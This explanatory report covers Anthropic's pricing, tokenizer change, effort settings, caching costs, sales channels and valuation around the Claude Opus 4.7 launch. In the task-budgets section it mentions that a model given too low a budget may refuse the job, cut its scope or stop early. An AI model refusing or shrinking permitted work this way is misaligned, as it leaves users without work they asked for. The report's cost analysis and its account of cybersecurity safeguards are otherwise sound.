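# Anthropic's pricing, distribution and valuation at the launch of Claude Opus 4.7

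## What did Anthropic sell when it released Claude Opus 4.7?

Claude Opus 4.7 is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that the American company Anthropic released on 16 April 2026. Customers used it to write software, analyse finances and draft documents. They paid either a monthly fee or a charge based on how much text the model read and wrote. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 6 April that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value (2)* (2026) reported that by the middle of the month investors had offered to invest in the company at valuations of about $800 billion or higher. Both figures reflected sales of a single family of products.

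### The company and the model

Anthropic dates from 2021. Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and his sister Daniela is its president (Fortune, 2026). It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to offer shares to the public, gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

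Anthropic's product is Claude, a family of large language models. A large language model learns to predict the next word from large amounts of text, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out instructions. The investment firm InterCapital describes three tiers: Opus for complex reasoning and long tasks, Sonnet for most everyday requests, and Haiku for fast, cheap jobs such as routing customer-support messages. Opus 4.7 was a new version of the top tier.

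Anthropic put software engineering first in its launch announcement. It said that early users could hand over difficult coding work they had previously needed to supervise closely, and that the model found ways to check its own results before reporting back. The company also advertised better financial analysis and better use of notes that the model keeps in files during long jobs. Opus 4.7 accepted images of up to about 3.75 megapixels, more than three times the limit of earlier Claude models, which helps it read dense screenshots and complicated diagrams.

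Opus 4.7 replaced Opus 4.6, which had come out ten weeks earlier, on 5 February. Anthropic called the new model a direct upgrade and kept the price the same. But Opus 4.7 followed instructions more literally than its predecessors, so prompts written for older models could produce unexpected results, and Anthropic advised customers to adjust them.

How much Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 depends on the measure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic's launch chart put the new model ahead of Opus 4.6 and of rival models from OpenAI and Google on several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, an outside assessment, shows a smaller improvement. It gives the model 157 points on a composite index of capability, against 156 for Opus 4.6 and 160 for the model that OpenAI had released on 5 March. The index includes subjects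 such as chess puzzles and advanced mathematics, so the coding ability that Anthropic was advertising may have improved more than the one-point rise suggests. On the chess puzzles alone, the score rose from 21% to 41%. Opus 4.7 ranked third of the 176 models that Epoch AI followed at the time of its release, and has since fallen to 30th of 240.

Anthropic had a stronger model than Opus 4.7 but did not offer it to the public. It had introduced that model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April, and in the Opus 4.7 announcement it described the new release as "less broadly capable" than Mythos. Mythos is a general-purpose model that can also find security flaws in software, and Anthropic warned that it might power cyberattacks if software makers had no chance to test their defences first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Anthropic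 therefore limited access to a chosen group. Its *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and adds more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The price per token was five times that of Opus 4.7, but Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so Mythos was closer to a subsidised trial than to a product on general sale.

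Anthropic wanted to test its safeguards on a weaker model before releasing a Mythos-class model, and Opus 4.7 was the first to carry them. During training, the company experimented with ways to limit the model's cyberattack and cyberdefence abilities without weakening its others. It also added filters that detect and block requests for prohibited or high-risk security work, and invited security professionals with legitimate needs to apply to a verification programme. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Opus 4.7 had been the most capable Claude model on general sale for less than eight weeks.

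### Tokens, the API and the two prices

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text before the model processes it. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a Claude token at about 3.5 English characters, though this varies by language. Anthropic quotes its prices per million tokens, which at that ratio is roughly 600,000 English words.

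Most software reaches Claude through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's program sends a request with instructions and any material the model needs, such as a contract or a body of code, and the model sends back a reply. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those rates, a company that sends in a 10,000-token report and gets back a 2,000-token summary pays five cents for the input and five cents for the output.

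According to the research firm Sacra, developers use the API to build Claude into their own products and to build agents around a company's data and systems. An agent is a program in which the model works through a task in many steps, using other software along the way. One instruction from a person can trigger many requests, each of which adds to the bill.

The two rates have a technical origin, since a model handles a request in two stages. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025), a paper on scheduling this work, describes both stages.

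In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes all the tokens in the prompt in parallel. This keeps the chips busy, and each token costs little to process. In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. Each step requires a full pass through the model but produces only one token per request, and the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Operators reduce this waste by running the decode steps of many customers' requests together.

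Commercial prices reflect this difference, as *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, but only loosely. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and finds that output tokens cost five to six times as much as input tokens. The gap in energy use can be far wider. *The Cost of Context* (2026) measured it in vLLM, a program for running language models, and found that one output token took roughly 850 times as much energy as one input token with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, and about 750 times as much with 112,000 tokens. Electricity is only part of the cost of a reply, and Anthropic's own systems may behave differently, so these ratios are weak evidence about its margins. But they suggest that the five-to-one price ratio is a commercial decision. According to *DeServe* (2025), some sellers charge a single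 rate for both kinds of token because it is simpler.

Because of this split, a customer's bill depends as much on the type of work as on the amount. A job that reads long documents and returns a short verdict costs less for its size than one that writes thousands of lines of code.

### Subscriptions and seats

Anthropic earned money from Claude in three ways. The first was metered use of the API, and the second was individual subscriptions. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan* lists a free plan for occasional use, a Pro plan at $20 a month or $200 a year, and two levels of a Max plan at $100 and $200 a month. Subscribers pay a fixed fee for usage up to a limit. When they use Claude more within that limit, Anthropic's costs rise but its revenue does not, whereas its revenue from an API customer rises roughly in proportion to use.

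Company contracts, priced by the seat, were the third source of income. A seat gives one named employee access to Claude for a monthly charge. Smaller organizations could take the Team plan, whose seats cost $25 or $125 a month in April 2026, according to Zenken's *Claude Plan Comparison*. Larger ones bought Claude Enterprise. An Enterprise seat included Claude on the web, desktop and phones, as well as Claude Code, which writes and edits software, and Cowork, which applies similar abilities to other office work.

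A seat does not necessarily include the tokens an employee uses. Under older Enterprise contracts, companies paid up to $200 a month per user and received a set amount of discounted usage, while newer contracts charged $20 per user and billed usage separately, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Switches to Usage-Based Billing for Enterprise Customers*. TechFinitive's *Claude token fees end the era of all-you-can-eat AI* quotes Anthropic's help page as saying "Usage isn't included in the seat fee". The newer contracts work much like the API with a small fee per user added.

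Businesses supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. A single product can bring in revenue through more than one of the three ways of paying, since individual subscribers and company employees can both use Claude Code. By February 2026, Claude Code had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion for the whole company. Business customers accounted for over half of Claude Code's revenue.

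### The February 2026 funding round

Anthropic had no public share price in February 2026. It stated in its October filing that no public market for its shares had existed up to then. When investors agree to buy new shares from a private company, the price per share multiplied by the number of shares gives the company's valuation. The pre-money valuation is the company's value before the investment, and the post-money valuation adds the new cash. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion, which made its post-money valuation $380 billion.

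Investors got just under 8% of Anthropic, which is their $30 billion divided by the company's $380 billion valuation after the investment. Orrick's *Pre-Money Valuation* gives a simpler example, in which an investor puts $2 million into a company worth $8 million and owns 20% of the resulting $10 million company.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 12 February that the Singaporean investor GIC and the investment firm Coatue had led the February round, its Series G. Dozens of other investors took part. The total included part of the money that Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia had already promised. Microsoft also sold access to Claude through its cloud platform, and Nvidia made some of the chips on which Claude ran.

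Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers*, so the February price was about double the September figure. The February valuation is less firm than a listed company's market value, because investors negotiated the price for a stake of about 8%, and the calculation then applied it to the other 92%, which nobody was buying on those terms. Such rounds also usually involve preferred stock, as Carta's *Pre-money vs. post-money valuations* explains. Preferred stock can give its holders the right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders, so its price may overstate what the ordinary shares are worth.

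Press reports in April compared the new offers with either the $350 billion figure or the $380 billion one. An offer at $800 billion is about 2.3 times the first and 2.1 times the second.

### From the funding round to the launch

The date of the billing report is not the date of the change itself. In a correction of 17 April, Gizmodo noted that Anthropic had introduced usage-based pricing late in 2025. The main events, all in 2026, were these:

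- **12 February:** Anthropic announces its $30 billion Series G round at $380 billion post-money.
- **6 April:** Anthropic announces that its annualized revenue has passed $30 billion.
- **14 April:** The Information reports that large customers now pay for usage on top of their seats.
- **14 April:** Business Insider reports investor offers at up to $800 billion, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic draws VC interest at up to $800 billion valuation*.
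- **16 April:** Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7.

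## What was the list price, and how did it compare?

Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of what Anthropic had charged for its Opus models until November 2025. It still cost much more than OpenAI's leading model. Customers could pay less than the list price, because Anthropic charged far less for text the model had already processed and half price for requests that didn't need an immediate response.

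### The rate card

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), in force from 12 May, gives these prices for Opus 4.7 on the company's own API, in dollars per million tokens:

| What the customer pays for | Standard | Batch | US-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $5.00 | $2.50 | $5.50 |
| Output | $25.00 | $12.50 | $27.50 |
| Cache write, kept for five minutes | $6.25 | $3.125 | $6.875 |
| Cache write, kept for one hour | $10.00 | $5.00 | $11.00 |
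| Cache read | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.55 |

The launch announcement lists the same input and output prices, and all the figures are unchanged in the later edition of Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), effective 31 August.

Input includes instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the results of any tools the model has used. Output includes the reasoning the model does before it answers.

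The next three lines are prices for prompt caching. A program that holds a long conversation with Claude resends the earlier part with every request. Caching lets Anthropic store the processed text and reuse it, so the model doesn't have to process it again each time. Anthropic's price documentation, *Pricing*, gives each rate as a multiple of the input price: 1.25 times to store text for five minutes, 2 times to store it for an hour, and 0.1 times to read it back. Each read also restarts the storage period.

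Caching therefore costs more at first but saves money when the same text is reused enough. If a passage costs $1 to send as ordinary input, storing it for five minutes and reading it back once costs $1.35, compared with $2 for sending it twice. Storing it for an hour costs $2, so one read brings the total to $2.10, which is more than sending it twice. A second read brings the total to $2.20, compared with $3 without caching.

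Batch processing halves every price in the table. The customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Anthropic presumably gives the discount because it can run these jobs when demand for its chips is lower. The batch and caching discounts combine, so a cache read in a batch costs a twentieth of the standard input price.

The last column shows prices for customers who need their requests processed in the United States. By default, Anthropic may send a request to computers in any country where it operates. Restricting requests to computers in the United States multiplies every token price by 1.1. Amazon and Google have their own regional surcharges.

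Anthropic also charges $10 per thousand web searches, on top of the tokens that the results add to the input. Customers who have Anthropic run their agents pay $0.08 for each hour an agent is active. Fast mode, which produces output more quickly, costs six times the standard rate, at $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. The May rate card lists fast mode only for Opus 4.6, but later documentation also lists it for Opus 4.7.

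These are list prices. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, so its largest customers may have paid less.

### What an agent session cost

Suppose that over one session an agent reads 1.8 million tokens from the cache, adds 200,000 new tokens to it for five minutes at a time, and writes 50,000 tokens of output. At Opus 4.7's prices, the bill is:

- **Cache reads:** 1.8 million tokens at $0.50 per million, or $0.90.
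- **Cache writes:** 200,000 tokens at $6.25 per million, or $1.25.
- **Output:** 50,000 tokens at $25 per million, or $1.25.

The total is $3.40. Without caching, the customer would pay $10 for the 2 million input tokens at full price and the same $1.25 for output, or $11.25 in total, so caching saves about 70%.

The 1.8 million figure comes entirely from resending earlier tokens. A session with 200,000 tokens of new material reaches it in 19 requests if each adds about 10,500 tokens. The first request sends 10,500 tokens, the second sends those again with 10,500 more, and so on, until the program has sent about 2 million tokens in all. Doubling the number of requests would roughly quadruple that total. For long agent sessions, the cache-read price can therefore matter more than the $5 input price that Anthropic advertised.

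Caching also changes which part of the work is expensive. In this session, output makes up about 2% of the tokens and 37% of the bill. Cache reads make up 88% of the tokens but only 26% of the bill.

The saving depends on the cache not expiring. If the agent stops for more than five minutes near the end, perhaps because an employee has to approve something, the program must store the whole conversation again. That costs $1.25 for 200,000 tokens, instead of the 10 cents it would have cost to read them. The one-hour cache avoids this problem but would raise the session's cost from $3.40 to $4.15.

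Caching saves less when a session repeats less text. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, which uses a later Opus model at the same prices, a one-hour job with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs about 71 cents, including the hourly fee. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the job costs about 53 cents, or 26% less. The example leaves out the cost of storing the text in the cache.

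### How the price of Opus changed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, the same as earlier Opus models. It has cut the price twice since then. The last column below shows what the session above would cost at each set of prices, with caching and the same number of tokens.

| Price in force from | Models | Input | Output | Cache read | Example session |
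|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Opus 4, 4.1 | $15 | $75 | $1.50 | $10.20 |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | $3.40 |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $2.36 |

The first cut, with Opus 4.5, lowered every price by two-thirds. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* gives the reason as "making Opus-level capabilities accessible to even more users, teams, and enterprises". One early customer quoted there had found previous Opus models "cost prohibitive". The news site The Decoder called the cut a response to growing price pressure in the market. That is the site's inference, but both explanations could be true, since a company losing customers to cheaper rivals would also want more users.

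Opus 4.6 kept the $5 and $25 prices in February 2026, but Anthropic charged $10 for input and $37.50 for output on prompts of more than 200,000 tokens. It later removed this surcharge, as Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* explains, and Opus 4.7 never had it. Customers with prompts this long therefore paid half as much per input token in April as in early February, although the advertised price had not changed.

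Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* describes the second cut, which put input and output prices 20% below those of Opus 5 and the cache-read price 60% below. Because agents reread so much text, the example session becomes 31% cheaper. Anthropic estimates that typical work costs about 40% less than on Opus 5, since the new model also uses fewer tokens per task. The example session would reach 40% if Opus 5.5 used about 14% fewer tokens of each kind, which is plausible, but the 40% figure is Anthropic's own estimate for a product it sells.

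### Opus 4.7 against other models

Anthropic sold models both above and below Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model offered only to selected organizations, cost $25 for input and $125 for output after participants used up their free credits. WaveSpeed's *Mythos Pricing and Access* takes these figures from Anthropic's page on the programme, and the comparison site LLM Stats lists the same prices. Anthropic later said that Fable 5, at $10 and $50, cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which is consistent with these figures.

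Sonnet 4.6 was cheaper than Opus at $3 and $15, and Haiku 4.5 was cheaper still at $1 and $5. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 Pricing* suggests having Opus plan a job and a cheaper model carry it out, so that only a small share of the tokens is billed at the Opus price.

OpenAI's main competing model was GPT-5.4. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists it at $2.50 for input and $15 for output, citing OpenAI's price page. The listing dates from September, so it matches the April price only if OpenAI did not change the price in between.

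The table compares these models on the example session without caching, since the companies' caching terms may differ.

| Model | Input | Output | Example session, no caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $25.00 | $125.00 | $56.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $11.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $6.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $5.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $2.25 |

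OpenAI charged about as much for its flagship as Anthropic did for its middle tier. Opus 4.7 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4 per input token and two-thirds more per output token. The cost of the same job could differ by another ratio, because the two companies' tokenizers split text differently and one model may need fewer attempts or write less on the way to an answer. The table assumes equal token counts, which real jobs would rarely have.

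By the autumn, several prices had converged. In Franzen's September list, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol both cost $2 and $10. The Sonnet 5 price was originally a temporary offer that Anthropic planned to raise to $3 and $15 on 1 September, but a later version of Anthropic's *Pricing* cancels the increase. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026), the introductory price of Google's Gemini 4 Argon was due to rise on 1 December to $4 and $20, the same as Opus 5.5. The cancelled increase suggests that Anthropic had less freedom to raise prices than it had expected, though matching prices do not prove that the companies were reacting to one another.

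### Why Anthropic kept the price

Anthropic gave no reason for leaving the price unchanged in April. Its announcement says only that pricing "remains the same as Opus 4.6".

The simplest explanation for the unchanged price is that Anthropic usually keeps a tier's price when it releases a new model. On its May rate card, every Sonnet model from Claude 3 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Every Opus model from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.1 costs $15 and $75, and the next five Opus models cost $5 and $25. Given that record, a price change in April would have needed more explanation than keeping the price the same. Anthropic does sometimes raise a tier's price, however, as it did with Haiku 4.5, which cost 25% more than Haiku 3.5.

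Competition may also have discouraged Anthropic from raising the price. An increase would have widened the price gap with GPT-5.4, and Epoch AI rated Opus 4.7 only one point above Opus 4.6. A cut would have reduced income from each sale while Anthropic's sales were growing quickly at the existing price.

The new tokenizer can split the same text into more tokens, so Anthropic could collect more for the same document without changing its list prices. There is no evidence that this was why Anthropic changed the tokenizer, and it disclosed the change in the launch announcement.

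## Did an unchanged price mean an unchanged bill?

The price per token stayed the same, but many bills changed. Opus 4.7 split the same text into more tokens than Opus 4.6 did, and it could use more or fewer tokens to finish a job. In one large set of customer records, the cost of most requests rose by 12% to 27%. On a fixed suite of benchmarks, the cost fell by 11%.

Anthropic gave two reasons in its launch announcement why token use could rise for customers moving from Opus 4.6. A new tokenizer turned the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content. The new model also thought more at higher effort settings, particularly late in long agent sessions, and so produced more output tokens.

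### The new tokenizer

Lydia Hallie of Anthropic explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) that a tokenizer can only cut text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. If a word was one piece under the old vocabulary but is two under the new one, the customer pays for two tokens instead of one. Anthropic said the new tokenizer improves how the model processes text, but gave no details.

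At the top of Anthropic's range, where the same text produces 35% more tokens, the $5 input price is equivalent to $6.75 per million old tokens, and the $25 output price to $33.75. Caching lowers the bill but not the percentage increase, because the number of cached tokens rises too. The agent session that cost $3.40 with caching would cost $4.59 if every token count rose by 35%.

Outsiders could check the range, because Anthropic runs a service that counts the tokens in a text for any Claude model. The developer Simon Willison built a tool on it, and Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, reports these counts:

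| Material | Opus 4.6 tokens | Opus 4.7 tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7's system prompt (its standing instructions) | 5,039 | 7,335 | 1.46 |
| Text-heavy PDF, 30 pages | 56,482 | 60,934 | 1.08 |
| Large screenshot, 3456 by 2234 pixels | 1,578 | 4,744 | 3.01 |
| Small image, 682 by 318 pixels | 310 | 314 | 1.01 |

The large screenshot's token count tripled because Opus 4.7 accepts images at higher resolution, not because of the tokenizer. Customers who don't need the extra detail can shrink their images before sending them.

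Other counts of plain text were close to Willison's first result. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that the developer Abhishek Ray found an average ratio of 1.325 for real Claude Code material and 1.47 for technical documentation. It also cites a public tool, billchambers.me's *Tokenomics*, where 483 submissions averaged 37.4% more tokens and 37.4% higher cost per request. The two percentages match because the tool counts only the tokens in the request, not those in the reply, and applies the same price to both models.

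These counts are reliable for the texts they cover, since they use Anthropic's own counter. But the samples are small, and people chose what to submit. The counts suggest that code and technical prose often fell near or above the top of Anthropic's range. Willison therefore expected Opus 4.7 to be around 40% more expensive, which would be right only if the model wrote as much as before.

### Effort levels

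Thinking is text that the model writes to work through a problem before and between its actions. It counts as output, so a customer can pay for thousands of tokens that never appear in the answer.

Customers control this with a setting called effort. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels for Opus 4.7: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The setting affects everything the model writes, including its visible answer and its instructions to other software. Hallie says that at higher levels the model also tends to read more files and run more tests, which adds input tokens. In her teaching example, which is not a measured average, one prompt produces roughly seven times as many tokens at high effort as at a lower level.

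The xhigh level was new with Opus 4.7. Anthropic recommended it as the starting point for coding and agents, and told customers to expect "meaningfully higher token usage" than at the high level. It advised keeping max for the hardest problems, because on most work it adds significant cost for relatively small gains.

Anthropic also made xhigh the default in Claude Code. Users who had never chosen a level moved to it automatically, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026). The API default was the high level. A Claude Code user could therefore use more tokens after the upgrade without changing any setting, even apart from the effect of the new tokenizer.

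Customers could also lower the effort setting. Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 outperformed Opus 4.6 at the same low or medium setting, sometimes with fewer tokens. Caitlin Colgrove of the data-analysis company Hex, quoted in Anthropic's launch material, found Opus 4.7 at low effort roughly equal to Opus 4.6 at medium. If that held for other customers, stepping down one level might have offset much of the tokenizer's added cost. However, Anthropic chose which testers to quote. Opus 4.7 also followed low settings more strictly than Opus 4.6, so it could reason too little about a complex problem.

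Switching levels mid-session could also cost money, because a change can invalidate the cache and the customer then has to pay to store the conversation again.

### Task budgets

With Opus 4.7, developers could no longer limit spending by setting a fixed number of thinking tokens, because the model now determined at each step whether to think and for how long. Anthropic introduced task budgets in the same release, as a public beta on the API.

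A developer gives the model a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for a whole job. Anthropic's system then inserts a countdown into the conversation, which the model uses to decide what to do first and when to finish. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it to complete an action. The enforced limit is a separate setting, max_tokens, which cuts off the output of a single request. An agent's job can involve many requests, so neither setting strictly limits its total cost.

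A task budget also differs from the bill because it counts each piece of text once, while the customer pays for that text again every time the agent's program resends it. If the budget is too low, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, the model may refuse the job, reduce its scope or stop early.

Task budgets don't work in Claude Code or Cowork, so they couldn't help the programmers whose default effort level had just gone up. The later edition of Anthropic's *Task budgets*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, still lists the feature as a beta.

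### From price per token to cost per task

Three numbers determine what a job costs:

**cost = price per token × token multiplier × tokens the task needs**

The multiplier is the number of tokens the new tokenizer produces for each old token. The last term is the amount of text the model reads and writes to finish the job, counted in old tokens. A customer does this calculation separately for input, output and cached text, then adds the results.

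Take a request with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens on Opus 4.6, without caching:

| Case | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 100,000 | 10,000 | $0.75 |
| Opus 4.7, same text, 35% more tokens | 135,000 | 13,500 | $1.01 |
| Opus 4.7, then 30% fewer output tokens | 135,000 | 9,450 | $0.91 |

Even with the shorter output, the request costs 21% more than before. Output would have to fall by 78% to bring the cost back to $0.75, because input, which the customer supplies, accounts for two-thirds of the cost.

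With the proportions reversed, to 10,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, the job costs $2.55 on Opus 4.6 and $3.44 after the 35% increase. If the model then needs 30% fewer output tokens, the cost falls to $2.43, slightly less than on Opus 4.6. Reducing output tokens therefore saves the most on jobs where output makes up most of the tokens.

The last term can outweigh the other two. Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* repeats an example from the investor Tomasz Tunguz, in which Opus 4.5 needed 76% fewer tokens than Sonnet to reach the same result. Opus cost two-thirds more per token, so the job cost 40% as much as it did with Sonnet (1.67 × 0.24). The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore argues that cost per task is the measure that matters, and that much of Mythos's fivefold price premium over Opus disappears because Mythos solves the same problem with fewer tokens.

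Hallie adds that this argument may not hold for routine work that both models can do. On such work, the larger model may use extra tokens to check its work, at a higher price per token, and so cost more for the same result.

### Measurements of the cost of work

Anthropic reported that token usage had improved at every effort level on an internal coding test. Its chart plotted the model's score against the tokens it used, so "improved" could mean either fewer tokens or a higher score for the same number of tokens. The model worked alone from a single prompt in the test, and Anthropic warned that the results might not represent interactive coding. It recommended that customers measure the difference on their own work.

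Anthropic said Opus 4.7 reasons more after each user message, which makes it more coherent over long sessions but tends to use more tokens. The company advised programmers to describe the whole task at the start and to group their questions together.

An outside test also found a saving. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran both models at max effort through its Intelligence Index, a fixed set of benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026), the cost of the run fell from about $4,970 on Opus 4.6 to $4,406 on Opus 4.7, while the score rose from 53 to 57. Output tokens fell 35%, from 157 million to 102 million, even though the new tokenizer produces more tokens for the same text.

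The cost of input also appears to have risen. At list prices, output accounts for about $3,925 of the Opus 4.6 total and $2,550 of the Opus 4.7 total. If the rest was input, the input cost rose from about $1,045 to $1,856, or 78%. The tokenizer alone would be unlikely to cause such a large increase, so Opus 4.7 probably also took more steps or read more material. At the time, Artificial Analysis did not count caching discounts, which would have reduced the input part of both totals, so the true saving may have been larger than 11%.

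In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began reporting cached input and an average cost per task, which is the cost of the whole run divided by the number of tasks.

Records of ordinary use show cost increases instead. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville analysed more than one million text-only requests made through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. The requests came from users who had mostly used Opus 4.6 and then switched to Opus 4.7. OpenRouter keeps its own token count, which is based on the number of characters and so doesn't change with the model. Summerville divided the amount billed by that count to compare the cost of equal amounts of text.

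| Prompt size (OpenRouter tokens) | Tokens for the same text | Median reply length | Cost for the same amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +45% | −62% | −1.6% |
| 2,000–10,000 | +42% | +4% | +27.2% |
| 10,000–25,000 | +34% | +30% | +25.2% |
| 25,000–50,000 | +32% | +13% | +21.3% |
| 50,000–128,000 | +32% | +19% | +11.9% |
| Over 128,000 | +33% | +26% | +15.3% |

Much shorter replies cancelled out the tokenizer's effect on the cost of short prompts. All longer prompts cost more, though the cost rose proportionally less than the number of tokens.

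Summerville attributes the difference to caching, since most of the extra tokens in long prompts were cheap cached ones. The discount on cached tokens can't fully explain this, because a bill still rises by a third if cached and uncached tokens both rise by a third. Bills for the longest prompts rose by only 15%, even though replies grew longer. A larger share of these customers' text probably came from the cache than before, which may reflect a change in how they worked as well as the change of model.

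The OpenRouter figures also leave out some possible savings, because they show the cost of a given amount of text rather than of a finished job. If Opus 4.7 solved a problem in eight requests where Opus 4.6 had needed ten, the saving would not appear. The users also may not have sent the same requests before and after the switch, and some may have given the better model harder work.

Jellyfish, which analyses the work of software teams, came closer to measuring the cost of the same work. It studied 17,000 Claude Code users who switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, and adjusted statistically for differences in the type and amount of work each developer did. The switch was associated with an average cost increase of 17%. Jellyfish attributes this to the tokenizer, but Claude Code's default effort level rose at the same launch and probably accounts for some of the increase.

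The increase was smaller for developers whose sessions involved more thinking. Jellyfish attributes this to input making up less of their bill. That explanation is incomplete, because Summerville found that token counts grew as much for output as for prompts. A more likely reason is that Opus 4.7 used fewer tokens for thinking on this kind of work, as it did in the Artificial Analysis run.

That would also explain why the benchmark run became cheaper while ordinary use became more expensive. Output made up about 79% of the cost of the Opus 4.6 benchmark run, so a 35% cut in output saved a lot. In the OpenRouter data, the typical reply to a prompt of more than 10,000 tokens was only 100 to 250 tokens long, and it grew with Opus 4.7. Most of the text in those requests was input, which a model cannot shorten by writing less.

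### Was "pricing remains the same" accurate?

Anthropic's statement was accurate about the price list, but the cost of processing a given text typically rose by about a third for code and technical prose, and it rose by 8% for Willison's PDF. Jellyfish's claim that Anthropic "quietly raised" the price goes too far, since the launch announcement gave a range for the increase and warned customers to plan for it. But the range was too narrow for some common material, and a customer who read only the sentence on pricing would have missed the change.

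The cost of finished work depends on the workload. Long coding sessions with large prompts and short replies probably cost 10% to 30% more. Short questions cost about the same. Hard problems that the model worked on alone, with a lot of thinking, could cost less and produce better answers. Several launch customers reported such savings. Anthropic quoted Michele Catasta, president of the coding platform Replit, as seeing the same quality at lower cost.

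The effect also depended on how a customer paid for Claude. The change directly affected the bills of API customers and of companies whose seat contracts billed usage separately. Individual subscribers paid the same monthly fee but used up their allowance faster. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the company had raised subscribers' limits to compensate.

A buyer could start estimating the cost of the upgrade by counting the tokens in its usual prompts under both tokenizers. This gave the ratio between the two counts, but not the number of tokens a job would need. To account for that, the buyer had to run a sample of its own jobs on both models, at the effort level it planned to use and with caching on. It could then calculate the cost per correct job by dividing each model's full bill, including failed attempts, by the number of jobs that model completed correctly.

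## Where could customers buy Opus 4.7, and what differed between sellers?

From release day, customers could buy Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all at the same standard price. Sellers that let customers choose the region where their requests were processed charged 10% more for that option. Only Anthropic and Google offered a half-price batch rate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invested in Anthropic, supplied it and competed with it, and Anthropic has warned investors that such overlapping roles can create conflicts of interest.

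### Who billed the customer and who ran the model

Anthropic sold the model through its own apps and API, billing customers and running the service itself. Herrera and Kahn (2026) point out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that cloud companies own the data centres and chips Claude runs on. A request sent directly to Anthropic could therefore still be processed in a cloud company's data centre.

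At launch, Anthropic also added a command to Claude Code that starts a separate session to look for bugs in a programmer's changes, and gave Pro and Max subscribers three of these reviews for free. It extended "auto mode" to Max subscribers as well. In this mode, Claude stops less often to ask for permission.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers access to models from many companies through a service called Bedrock. Amazon runs Claude on its own machines and bills the customer, but Anthropic is the legal seller and its terms govern use of the model, according to *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026). According to Amazon's model card for Opus 4.7, the charges appear on the customer's AWS bill under the model provider, not under Bedrock.

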